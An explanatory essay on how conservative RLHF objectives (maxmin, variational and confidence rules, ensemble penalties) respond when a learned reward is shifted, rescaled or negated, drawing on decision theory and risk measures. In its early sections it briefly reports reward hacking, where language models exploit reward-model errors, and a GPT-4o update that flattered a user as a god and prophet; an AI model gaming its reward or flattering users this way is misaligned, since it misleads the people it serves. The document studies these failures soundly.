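# How conservative objectives respond when a learned reward is shifted, rescaled or negated

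## What preference data settle about a reward and what they leave open

A reward model is a learned function that scores the output of an AI system. For a language model, it takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system toward behaviour that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as a rule. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps: training a language model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimizing the language model so that its responses score higher under that reward model.

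The zero point and unit of the reward scores are partly accidents of training. This does no harm when the optimizer only maximizes the score, but it can matter a good deal when the optimizer must also be cautious, because many cautious rules weigh the score against an estimate of how wrong it might be.

### From comparisons to scores

Annotators seldom supply the numbers themselves. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments at OpenAI that people struggled to give consistent absolute ratings, so they asked their labelers to pick the best of four responses instead. The usual arrangement now is to show two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn such choices into scores, developers mostly assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in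 1952:

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Applied to the difference between two responses' scores, it gives 50% when the scores are equal, 73% for a lead of 1 and 88% for a lead of 2. In practice the reward model is a pretrained language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. Training is logistic regression on score differences. It makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

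People's choices need not follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, no set of scores can reproduce those choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the target of training is then the Bradley-Terry model whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In the example above, if each pair is compared equally often, the closest model gives all three responses the same score. When some set of scores does fit people's choices, training on enough data recovers the true choice probabilities, but only for the kinds of pairs compared in the data.

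### Why optimizing the scores goes wrong

A reward model can be fairly accurate on responses like the ones annotators compared and badly wrong on others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes optimizing a language model against such a reward as "semi-adversarial", because the language model can score highly by exploiting the reward model's errors, and training moves its responses toward regions where errors are more likely. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimization. In the paper's experiments, models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while models tuned for summary quality wrote too much. The experiments also show that preference data leave much of the reward undetermined. Reward models that did about equally well on held-out comparisons, but came from separate pretraining runs, disagreed more than half the time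 about which of sixteen responses was best.

Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without being helpful, and an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, after which the model affirmed a user's feeling of being both a god and a prophet. He thinks RLHF can never fully solve the problem because the reward is a learned approximation.

One response is to use a conservative objective, which penalizes or restricts actions whose reward is uncertain or that depart from a safe default. The most common is a KL penalty on how far the language model moves from the model it started as. Others reduce the reward when several reward models disagree.

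### The zero point

Take any reward r and add to it a quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response. Then:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

r′(x, y₂) − r′(x, y₁) = r(x, y₂) + C(x) − r(x, y₁) − C(x) = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to both changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the likelihood of the data. The constant can differ for each prompt. One could add 5 to all rewards for answers to tax-law questions and subtract 40 from those for answers to poem requests, and no number of same-prompt comparisons would reveal the change. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

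Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) state in *ResponseRank* that, for a fixed set of items, the data determine scores up to a single constant only if chains of comparisons connect every item to every other in both directions. If annotators compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't determine how a poem's score compares with a program's. The fitted network will still score both, but their relative level will depend on its architecture, its starting weights and how it happens to generalize across prompts. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, are an exception because they fix a zero point. They also warn that two reward models can end up with different constants for the same prompt, which is a problem when taking the lower of their two scores.

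Developers can impose a convention on the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), recommends either normalizing the scores or using only the rankings they induce. Ziegler and colleagues normalized their reward to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over responses from their starting model. This removes one overall constant but not the differences in C(x) between prompts. Those differences also affect the reward's scale, because the variance across all prompts includes the variance of C(x). Dividing by the standard deviation therefore makes the size of every within-prompt gap depend on constants that the data don't determine.

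### The unit

The unit is a different case. Write p for the probability that an annotator prefers y₂, and solve the formula for the gap:

r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) = log(p / (1 − p))

The gap between two scores is the log-odds that a person chooses the higher-scored option. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 2 means about 7.4 to 1. Doubling every score therefore changes the predictions, and enough repeated choices would show the doubled model to be wrong. So the sigmoid fixes a unit for the reward, but that unit measures how consistently people choose one option over another, which need not match how much better they think it is.

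If annotators have real utilities u and choose with noise of scale s, they pick the second response with probability p = σ((u₂ − u₁) / s), and training recovers u/s. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry from a more general model and lists s = 1 among the assumptions it needs. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) introduces the same parameter as a temperature and sets it to 1. But noise can differ between annotators who care equally about a difference. If the true gap is 1 for two pools of annotators, and s is 1 in the first pool and 0.5 in the second, the first picks the better response 73% of the time and the second 88%. The fitted gap is then 1 for the first pool and 2 for the second, because it reflects both how much people care and how consistently they choose. Economists face the same difficulty. *Time will tell* (2018)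 shows that a majority for one option reveals which option has the higher utility if the noise is symmetric, and that response times can partly replace that assumption.

The strength of a preference matters whenever outcomes are uncertain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a system choosing between a risky action, usually good but occasionally catastrophic, and a safe one that is always mediocre. Knowing only the order of the outcomes is not enough to make that choice. In simulations where they knew the true utilities, an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to 50 comparisons produced utility gaps that correlated with the true ones at only about 0.5. Adding simulated response times, which tend to be shorter when a preference is strong, raised the correlation to 0.67 on noise-free data and 0.56 on a noisier simulation of human choice. Some annotators rate strength directly, but Lambert notes that developers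 usually discard the ratings. Meta's Llama 2 team used them, subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the loss so that stronger preferences pushed scores further apart. The Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing gains.

Most datasets also lack repeated choices. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to more than one labeler. With one label per pair, a flexible network can often rank every chosen response above the rejected one. Statisticians call such data separable, and no reward scale fits such data best. Each gap Δ is positive and contributes log(1 + e^(−Δ)) to the loss, so multiplying all the scores by any number above 1 shrinks every term and improves the fit.

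Zhu and colleagues show that fitting a reward to comparisons can fail badly. In their example, three options have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the data compare the first option with the second 1,000 times but with the third only once. Whichever option wins that single comparison, the best fit makes the gap between the first and third options infinite. The third option wins with probability 0.27, and an optimizer then picks it even though its true reward is 0. In practice, regularization (any pressure in training toward smaller or smoother functions) and early stopping keep scores finite. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to train for a single pass through the data. Two engineers who stop training at different points can end up with the same ranking but with scores on different scales.

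### Shifts, rescalings and negations

A shift adds a constant to a reward, which moves the zero point but leaves differences between rewards unchanged. A rescaling multiplies a reward by a positive constant, which changes the unit. Doing both replaces r with ar + b, where a is greater than zero. This is a positive affine transformation, such as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Negation replaces r with −r, which reverses the ranking, so it is not a positive affine transformation. When there are several reward models, a common transformation applies the same a and b to all of them, while a separate transformation uses different values for different models.

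An optimizer that maximizes expected reward over a fixed set of responses makes the same choice after any positive affine transformation. The expected value of ar + b is a times the expected value of r, plus b, and since a is positive the option that was highest stays highest. A prompt-dependent constant makes no difference either, because every response to the prompt receives it. (The argument needs the fixed set. When a system can affect how long an episode lasts, a constant added at every step changes the totals unequally.)

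Negating a reward makes the same optimizer pick the worst response instead of the best. Ziegler and colleagues did this by accident when a change to their code flipped the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit continuations very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

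### Which rewards the data cannot tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) turns these observations into a general theory. It treats a data source as a function f that takes a reward and returns what a learner would observe given unlimited data. If f gives the same output for two rewards, the data cannot distinguish them. A use of the reward is also a function, g, which might return an optimal policy, for example. The data suffice for that use exactly when any two rewards with the same output under f also have the same output under g.

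Their setting is sequential. A system moves through states, collects a reward at each transition, and the return is the discounted sum along its path, or trajectory. One transformation needs explaining. Potential shaping picks a function Φ of the state and adds to each transition the discounted Φ of the new state minus the Φ of the old one. Along a whole trajectory the terms cancel in sequence, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. If Φ equals the same k at every start, the return of every full trajectory shifts by −k. Leaving aside rewards on transitions that can never happen, the main results are these:

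| Data source or use | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of full trajectories | A shift of all returns |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | Nothing |
| Error-free comparisons of full trajectories | At least a shift and a rescaling |
| Choices between lotteries over full trajectories | Exactly a shift and a rescaling |
| A policy that picks actions with softmax probabilities | Potential shaping, and moving reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value |
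| The set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal, rescaling included |

Comparing fragments fixes the reward's zero point because an annotator can compare a single transition with an empty fragment, whose return is zero. Noisy comparisons carry more information than error-free ones because an annotator who errs more often when two returns are close reveals how close they are as well as their order. Error-free comparisons reveal only the order of the returns, which is not enough even to compute an optimal policy when the environment is random.

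Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage rests heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Human choices do not have that exact form, and Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no simple model will ever fully capture how preferences produce behaviour, so some error in the assumed model is unavoidable. The sequential theory also assumes that annotators can compare trajectories with different starting states, so a single constant k applies to all of them. Language-model annotators compare responses to one prompt at a time, so each prompt has its own constant.

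For someone who wants only the highest-scoring response, none of this ambiguity does damage. A conservative objective is a different g, and one has to check it separately. Suppose a reward model gives response A a score of 3 and response B a score of 2:

| | A | B | Gap | Predicted share preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 3 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| After adding 10 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 73% |
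| After doubling | 6 | 4 | 2 | 88% |

Suppose a learned reward gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2. A stays ahead if we add 10 to both scores or double them. Now suppose the optimizer subtracts a penalty of 1.5 from A because A's score is less certain. B then wins by 2 to 1.5 on the original scores and by 12 to 11.5 after the shift. After the doubling, A wins by 4.5 to 4 if the penalty stays at 1.5, but B wins by 4 to 3 if the penalty doubles too. Whether the penalty doubles depends on how the method computes uncertainty and combines it with the reward.

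## What utility theory asks a conservative objective to preserve

Whether a penalty should stay fixed when the scores double depends on what the scores represent. Utility theory gives an exact answer in the simplest case, where an agent knows the probability of every outcome. There is less agreement about what to do when the agent doesn't know these probabilities, which is the case that matters here.

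### Utility has no natural zero or unit

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern described an agent that ranks lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability attached to each. Suppose the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and also satisfies independence, which means that if the agent prefers lottery f to lottery g, it prefers a coin flip between f and h to the same coin flip between g and h, for any lottery h. Then there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. The only other functions that represent the ranking in this way are those of the form au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number.

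The reason becomes clear when one tries to measure u. Pick a good outcome G and a bad outcome B and give them any two numbers, with G's the higher. For an outcome x between them, find the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x for certain and a lottery that yields G with probability p and B otherwise. Then:

u(x) = p·u(G) + (1 − p)·u(B)

p = (u(x) − u(B)) / (u(G) − u(B))

The two starting numbers were arbitrary, and they determine a and b. The agent's preferences determine the probability p, which is a ratio of utility differences. Such ratios are therefore meaningful, but a single utility, or a single difference between two utilities, has no meaning until someone fixes a zero and a unit.

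People who know this theorem can still misapply it by forgetting to shift an outcome whose utility is 0. In the forum post *Quick puzzle about utility functions under affine transformations*, no ice cream has a utility of 0, vanilla 3 and chocolate 8. A 50% chance of chocolate, with no ice cream otherwise, is worth 4, so it beats vanilla for certain. Adding 4 to every utility, which the theorem permits, raises no ice cream to 4, vanilla to 7 and chocolate to 12. The gamble is then worth 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 4 = 8, which still beats 7. Someone who forgets to shift the utility of no ice cream will value the gamble at 6 and wrongly choose vanilla. One commenter recommends reasoning only with ratios of differences, which need three outcomes. Going from nothing to chocolate is 2.67 times as good as going from nothing to vanilla, both before and after the shift.

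The same mistake is easy to make with a learned reward. If a rule implicitly assigns zero to an outcome, such as a refusal or an episode that ends early, that outcome counts as a third, and a shift has to change its value too.

### Caution when the probabilities are unknown

Many people dislike uncertainty about the probabilities themselves, which expected utility theory doesn't allow for. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment, two urns each hold 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red, and urn B has black and red in unknown proportion. Players choose a colour and win $100 if the ball drawn is that colour. They typically don't care which colour they choose, but they would rather bet on urn A. No probability of drawing black from urn B fits these choices. Preferring to bet on black from A implies that the chance of black from B is below one half, and preferring red from A implies the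 same for red, but the two chances must add up to one.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, account for such players by giving them a set C of probabilities instead of a single one. The player values each bet at its expected utility under whichever probability in C is worst for that bet, and takes the bet with the highest value:

V(f) = min over p in C of E_p[u(f)]

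Say the player thinks urn B is between 30% and 70% black, and let winning be worth 1 and losing 0. Then either bet on B is worth 0.3 and either bet on A is worth 0.5.

This scheme applies to reward models if each state of the world is a hypothesis about which reward function is correct. A response y then has a score r₁(y) under the first hypothesis, r₂(y) under the second, and so on. V(y) is the lowest of these scores when C contains every probability distribution over the hypotheses, and a smaller C makes the rule less conservative.

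Players like this have a good reason to violate independence. They value a bet on black from urn B and a bet on red from urn B at 0.3 each. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the two bets gives a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, which is worth 0.5. The mixture is better than either bet alone because each bet hedges the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore keep independence only for mixtures with a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state and so can't hedge anything. They call this certainty independence: f is at least as good as g exactly when αf + (1 − α)x is at least as good as αg + (1 − α)x, for any constant act x and any α strictly between 0 and 1.

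This weaker axiom comes close to being affine invariance under another name. Mixing an act with x turns its utility in each state from u into αu + (1 − α)u(x). Changing α rescales the utilities, and changing x shifts them. Write I for the function that turns a list of utilities, one per state, into an overall value. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove, as a step toward their main theorem, that:

I(af + b) = a·I(f) + b, for a > 0

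We can check this by hand for the minimum. Each expectation E_p[au + b] equals aE_p[u] + b, and since a is positive, the same probability p gives the lowest value before and after the change. If winning is worth 15 instead of 1 and losing 5 instead of 0, a bet on urn B is worth 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 5 = 8 and a bet on urn A is worth 10. The old values were 0.3 and 0.5, so each new value is 10 times the old one plus 5.

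Maccheroni and Marinacci (2005), in *Certainty independence and the separation of utility and beliefs*, show for a general class of preferences that the utility function separates from the rest of the representation only if certainty independence holds. An engineer who wants to rescale a reward without changing any other setting therefore needs a rule that satisfies this axiom.

This theory uses a single u in every state, so the guarantee covers only the case where every reward hypothesis is transformed in the same way.

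### Rules that keep one half of the guarantee

Treating every probability in C as fully possible and every other as impossible is crude. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, replace the set with a cost function c(p), which is zero for the most credible probabilities and higher for the far-fetched:

V(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) }

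Economists call these variational preferences. Maxmin is the special case in which c is 0 inside C and infinite outside it. Another case, multiplier preferences, sets c(p) to θR(p‖q), where R is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from a reference probability q, as Cerreia-Vioglio (2011) sets out in *Objective Rationality and Uncertainty Averse Preferences*. (Its minimum works out to an exponential average of utility, a form it shares with KL-penalized training.)

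*The Structure of Variational Preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2014) compares certainty independence with the weaker axiom behind variational preferences. Under certainty independence, a preference between two mixtures still holds when both the constant act x and the mixing weight α change. The weaker axiom guarantees this only when x changes and α stays fixed. Changing x shifts utilities and changing α rescales them, so the weaker axiom guarantees that preferences are preserved under shifts but not under rescaling.

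For example, suppose there are two reward hypotheses. A risky response scores 4 under the first and 0 under the second, and a safe response scores 1 under both. The penalty is 0 for equal weights on the hypotheses, rises linearly to 1.5 as all the weight moves to the second, and is infinite for weights that favour the first. The risky response is then worth 1.5, the smaller of 2 (with equal weights) and 0 + 1.5 (with all the weight on the second hypothesis), and the safe response is worth 1.

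| | Risky | Safe | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1.5 | 1 | Risky |
| After adding 10 | 11.5 | 11 | Risky |
| After doubling, same cost | 1.5 | 2 | Safe |
| After doubling, cost doubled too | 3 | 2 | Risky |

Doubling the scores made this optimizer more cautious, but it makes an optimizer that subtracts a fixed penalty from uncertain scores less cautious. So the effect of inflated scores on caution depends on the objective. For a variational rule, multiplying u by a has the same effect on choices as dividing c by a. As a grows, the rule approaches a pure worst case over every probability of finite cost. As a shrinks, only the zero-cost probabilities matter, and if there is just one of them, the rule approaches ordinary expected utility. If nobody adjusts c, the unit of the reward in effect sets the amount of caution.

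A different class of preferences keeps rescaling and gives up shifts. Chateauneuf and Faro (2008), in *Ambiguity through Confidence Functions*, attach to each probability p a degree of confidence φ(p) between 0 and 1, discard probabilities below some threshold, and divide by the confidence:

V(f) = min over the remaining p of E_p[u(f)] / φ(p)

Dividing by a small confidence φ(p) inflates the expected utility, so a probability p that the agent doubts seldom determines the minimum. Multiplying every utility by a positive factor a multiplies the minimum by a, but adding a constant b to every utility adds b/φ(p), which differs from one p to the next. Suppose an agent has confidence 1 in one reward hypothesis and 0.5 in another, and 0.5 in any mixture of the two. A risky response scores 6 under the first and 1 under the second, so it is worth the smaller of 6 and 1/0.5, which is 2. A safe response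 that scores 3 under both is worth 3, so the agent prefers it. If 2 is added to every score, the risky response is worth the smaller of 8 and 3/0.5, which is 6, and the safe one is worth 5, so the agent now prefers the risky response.

The cause is explicit in Chateauneuf and Faro's theory, which assumes that a worst consequence exists, gives it a utility of exactly 0, and limits the independence axiom to mixtures with that consequence. These assumptions suit a lottery in which the worst outcome is winning nothing, but they suit a learned reward badly because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine a zero point. A method that has to give up half of affine invariance should therefore keep invariance to shifts rather than to rescaling.

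*Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) classifies all three classes by their ambiguity aversion. In its terms, variational preferences have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which means the dislike of uncertainty stays the same when every utility rises by the same amount. Confidence preferences have constant relative ambiguity aversion, and maxmin preferences have both properties.

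| Rule | Value of an option | After a shift | After a rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | E_p[u] | Same choice | Same choice |
| Maxmin | Lowest E_p[u] in a set | Same choice | Same choice |
| Variational | Lowest E_p[u] + c(p) | Same choice | Same choice only if c rescales too |
| Confidence | Lowest E_p[u] / φ(p) | Same choice only if one first subtracts the new zero | Same choice |

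### Relabelling a score and raising the stakes

Financial mathematicians arrived at the same division from a practical problem: how much capital a bank should hold against a risky position. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, define the risk ρ(X) of a position X as the amount of cash that one would have to add to make it acceptable to a supervisor. Two of the properties they discuss matter here:

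Cash invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) − m

Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X), for λ ≥ 0

A convex risk measure has cash invariance and never counts diversification as an increase in risk. A coherent one has positive homogeneity as well. Since a high ρ is bad, −ρ serves as a cautious valuation, and the match with the economists' classes is exact. A convex risk measure typically takes the form

−ρ(X) = min over Q of { E_Q[X] + α(Q) }

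where each Q is a probability model and α(Q) its penalty. (Strictly, the minimum may be an infimum.) This is the variational formula. In the coherent case α takes only the values 0 and infinity, which leaves maxmin.

Föllmer and Weber think positive homogeneity is questionable in finance, because it makes any multiple of an acceptable position acceptable, however large. This is a good objection when the position itself grows, since a bank that holds a thousand times as much of a bond may be unable to sell it without moving the price. The objection doesn't apply when the bank restates its accounts in cents. Both operations replace X with λX, but restating the accounts leaves the bank's holdings unchanged, so a sensible regulator multiplies the penalty by a hundred along with every other figure.

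Much of the evidence against constant attitudes to uncertainty concerns adding the same amount to every payoff. In *Three representations of preferences with decreasing absolute uncertainty aversion*, Xue (2012) imagines an urn with 33 red balls and 67 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red or on black pays $100 if it wins, on top of a sum t that the player receives in any case. For a player who is neutral toward known risks, certainty independence and its weak version both imply that whichever bet is better at t = 0 is also better at t = $10,000. Xue finds it reasonable for a richer player to switch from red, whose odds are known, to black. Some people do seem to behave this way. Fabbri and colleagues report an experiment by Baillon and Placido in which roughly 40% of subjects had constant absolute ambiguity aversion and another 40% became more tolerant of ambiguity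 as they became better off. In *Testable Implications of Translation Invariance and Homotheticity*, Chambers, Echenique and Saito (2016) tested maxmin as a whole on 129 people who had divided tokens between uncertain payoffs. Only about 3% to 8%, depending on the type of decision, chose as maxmin allows, though a single inconsistent choice can be enough to fail the test.

The extra $10,000 in Xue's example is real money that a person may reasonably care about having, but an extra 10 in a retrained reward model's scores doesn't reflect an improvement in any response. None of this therefore justifies a reward optimizer changing its choice when someone adds 10 to its scores.

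Another argument for shift invariance applies to real improvements, but only in some settings. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study agents that receive something in every period and plan ahead by the same rule at each step. If such an agent always prefers a plan that does better in every state, its valuation I of uncertain prospects must satisfy I(f + k) = I(f) + k for constant k. If it is also averse to ambiguity, its preferences are variational. The same paper finds no such restriction when there is only a final payoff, as is usual for a language model that gets one score per response.

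### Strict invariance and invariance after resetting parameters

The variational optimizer in the table above changed its mind when the scores doubled, and it would be natural to call it irrational. That would be wrong. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues give a formula that recovers the cost function from the agent's choices:

c(p) = the largest value, over all acts f, of u(x_f) − E_p[u(f)]

Here x_f is the constant outcome that the agent finds exactly as good as f. When u becomes au + b, the two copies of b cancel and a factors out, so the new cost function is a·c(p). The cost is in the same units as utility, so doubling u without doubling c is like converting a price list from euros to yen and leaving the delivery charge at 5. The formula then misdescribes the agent's preferences, which have not changed.

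So there are two standards, and it helps to treat them separately. Let D(r; k) be the option a method chooses, given a reward r and a parameter k such as a penalty coefficient.

- **Strict invariance** holds if D(ar + b; k) = D(r; k), with k left as it was.
- **Invariance after resetting parameters** holds if D(ar + b; k′) = D(r; k) for some new value k′ that depends on k, a and b.

Maxmin passes the strict test, while multiplier preferences pass only the looser one, by setting θ′ = aθ. Even the decision-maker in Xue's example passes the looser test, for shifts as well as rescalings. One of Xue's representations has a function η that sets how far the agent departs from its best-guess probabilities at each level of utility. When u becomes au + b, the new function satisfies η′(aφ + b) = η(φ), so the agent is as cautious about each prospect as before.

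Almost any rule can meet the looser standard if its parameter is allowed to be a flexible enough function. The standard's practical value depends on whether anyone knows a and b. An engineer who multiplies a reward by 10 knows how to adjust the penalty coefficient. But an engineer who retrains a reward model, and gets the same ranking with scores spread 1.7 times as widely, may keep the old coefficient without noticing that the method has become more or less cautious. Measuring the spread of the scores can help correct for a change of unit. There may be nothing to measure for the zero point, and one penalty coefficient can't correct for thousands of unknown constants, one for each prompt. So it is reasonable to demand strict invariance under shifts, but to accept resetting the coefficient after a change of unit if the method includes a workable way to find the new value.

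### Negation

Everything so far assumes that *a* > 0. If *a* = −1, the ranking by expected utility is exactly reversed. The learned reward's zero and unit may be arbitrary, but its sign indicates which responses people want, so a method's behavior should change when the sign does.

Cautious rules respond in a lopsided way. The lowest of a set of negated scores is the negative of the highest original score:

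min(−r₁, −r₂, …) = −max(r₁, r₂, …)

A pessimist given −r therefore picks the response whose most optimistic original score is lowest. This is not the reverse of what the pessimist did before. Take again the risky response that scores 4 or 0 and the safe response that scores 1 under both hypotheses, and for the mean give the hypotheses equal weight:

| Rule | Choice with r | Choice with −r |
|---|---|---|
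| Mean | Risky (2 against 1) | Safe (−1 against −2) |
| Minimum | Safe (1 against 0) | Safe (−1 against −4) |
| Maximum | Risky (4 against 1) | Risky (0 against −1) |

Negating the reward reverses only the choice based on the mean. The pessimist takes the safe response both times, and the optimist gambles both times. The same thing happens with any rule that subtracts a penalty P for uncertainty, if P is large enough. The rule maximizes r − P before the negation and −r − P after it, because the models disagree about a reward just as much when its sign is flipped. A large enough P therefore leads to the same choice for r and −r. That may be acceptable if the choice is to do nothing, but it is worrying if the choice is merely a response on which the models agree.

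Xue's paper also has a representation that puts a weight λ on the worst case and 1 − λ on the best. If λ is fixed (Xue lets it vary with the prospect), negation swaps the weights, so the ranking reverses exactly only when λ is one half. Affine invariance and pessimism are separate properties, since a fixed mixture passes the strict test for shifts and rescalings at any λ. *Cautious Dual-Self Expected Utility and Weak Uncertainty Aversion* (Nakamura and Yanagita, 2025) keeps certainty independence but weakens the pessimism, because laboratory subjects who usually avoid ambiguity sometimes seek it. It assumes a taste for mixing two equally good bets only when the mixture removes all the uncertainty. In the resulting rule, an optimistic self and a pessimistic self together choose the probability. The rule computes one value with the optimist moving first and another with the pessimist moving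 first, and takes the lower. Each step is a maximum or minimum of expectations, so any positive affine transformation carries through to the final value, and negation swaps the two selves' roles.

Negation can also happen by accident, sometimes more subtly than the flipped sign in OpenAI's early experiments. Some programs maximize rewards and others minimize losses, where a loss is a negated reward. To be cautious, a program should use the minimum of several rewards or the maximum of several losses. If a programmer switches from rewards to losses but leaves the minimum in place, the program will use the most optimistic estimate instead of the most cautious one.

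### Why not just maximize the mean?

The mean is the only rule in the last table that handles all three transformations correctly, and utility theory gives a further argument for it. Suppose an agent gives probability wᵢ to the hypothesis that rᵢ is the correct reward. The expected true reward of response y is then Σ wᵢrᵢ(y), the weighted mean of its scores. If the rewards are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, this mean already includes the agent's attitude to risk, because the lotteries used to measure u would have revealed it. Subtracting a further penalty for uncertainty counts the same risk twice and violates independence. By this argument, an optimizer that chooses a certain 1 over the risky response, with its mean of 2, gives up expected utility and gains nothing in return.

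This argument is valid, and an agent that met its conditions should follow it, but learned rewards meet them poorly. The unit of a learned reward partly reflects how consistently annotators choose, so the scores aren't guaranteed to include the right attitude to risk. The weights wᵢ are also doubtful. Giving five reward models trained from different random starting points a fifth of the weight each is a convention, since the models are not draws from anyone's considered beliefs about human values.

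Ambiguity aversion starts from that second weakness. If the agent can't trust any single set of weights, it can be sure that one response is better than another only when its expected reward is higher under every set of weights in C. Cerreia-Vioglio treats this unanimous ranking as the part of its preferences that an agent can strongly justify. The ranking stays the same under any positive affine transformation and reverses exactly under negation. It also leaves many pairs of options unranked, so an agent that has to act needs some way to choose between them. Maxmin and variational preferences are two cautious ways to do this. A defender of the mean can reply that picking one set of weights would settle the unranked pairs just as well and would also satisfy independence. The choice between these positions seems to depend on how bad the worst case is. An agent choosing between two summaries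 of a news story loses little by averaging, but one that might do irreversible damage under a single plausible hypothesis has more reason to give that hypothesis extra weight.

Another reply, which needs no special attitude to uncertainty, is that an optimizer picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to pick one that is too high. Imagine ten responses that are each worth 0, with scores that are independently and equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low, and an eleventh that is worth 0.5 and has an exact score. Every score is correct on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten scores +1 is 1 − 1/1024, so the optimizer nearly always ends up with 0 when it could have had 0.5. Searching over more responses makes this worse, and so does training a model against the reward. A large enough penalty on uncertain scores would have made the optimizer choose the eleventh response.

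Strictly speaking, this shows only that a raw score is not the mean to maximize. The correct mean takes into account what the agent knew beforehand. If true values have a prior mean μ and variance τ², a score s has error variance σ², and both distributions are normal, the best estimate is:

m = μ + k(s − μ), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Noisier scores have a smaller k and move further toward μ, so maximizing m is cautious in practice without a separate penalty. It also passes the looser invariance test, provided the prior is transformed along with the scores. When s becomes a·s + b, k then stays the same and m becomes a·m + b. If the prior stays fixed, the ranking can change. For example, when μ is 0, a noisy score of 3 with a k of 0.5 gives an estimate of 1.5, and an exact score of 1 gives an estimate of 1, so the noisy response ranks higher. Adding 2 to both scores while leaving μ at 0 changes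 the estimates to 2.5 and 3, and the exact one ranks higher. If μ also moves to 2, the estimates are 3.5 and 3, which restores the original order.

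## Subtracting the disagreement among reward models

To discount uncertain scores, an optimizer needs an estimate of each score's uncertainty, which a single ordinary reward model doesn't provide. The usual remedy is to train an ensemble of several reward models for the same task, score each response with all of them, and treat the spread of the scores as the uncertainty. Liu, Shi and Sun write the general rule as the reward minus λ times an uncertainty score, where λ sets how conservative the optimizer is.

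### Three rules under a common transformation

Suppose n reward models give a response the scores r₁, …, rₙ, with mean m and standard deviation s. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested two cautious ways of combining the scores. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance s² from m, and worst-case optimization takes the lowest score. Other researchers subtract a multiple of s.

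Variance rule: V = m − λs²

Standard-deviation rule: V = m − ks

Minimum: V = min(r₁, …, rₙ)

Now replace every score r with ar + b, using the same a and b for every model. The mean becomes am + b. The standard deviation becomes as, because b cancels when we subtract the mean from each score, and the variance becomes a²s². So the new values are:

Variance rule: am + b − λa²s² = a(m − (aλ)s²) + b

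Standard-deviation rule: am + b − kas = a(m − ks) + b

Minimum: a·min(r₁, …, rₙ) + b

The outer a and b are the same for every response, so they don't affect which response scores highest. A shift therefore doesn't change the choices made by any of the three rules, even if it differs between prompts, as long as every model in the ensemble gets the same shift for a given prompt. Rescaling doesn't change the choices of the standard-deviation rule or the minimum either, so both are strictly invariant. For the variance rule, rescaling has the same effect as multiplying λ by a, so the rule keeps its choices only if λ is reset to λ/a. If rewards are in points, variances are in points squared, so λ has to be in units of "per point", whereas the coefficient k has no units.

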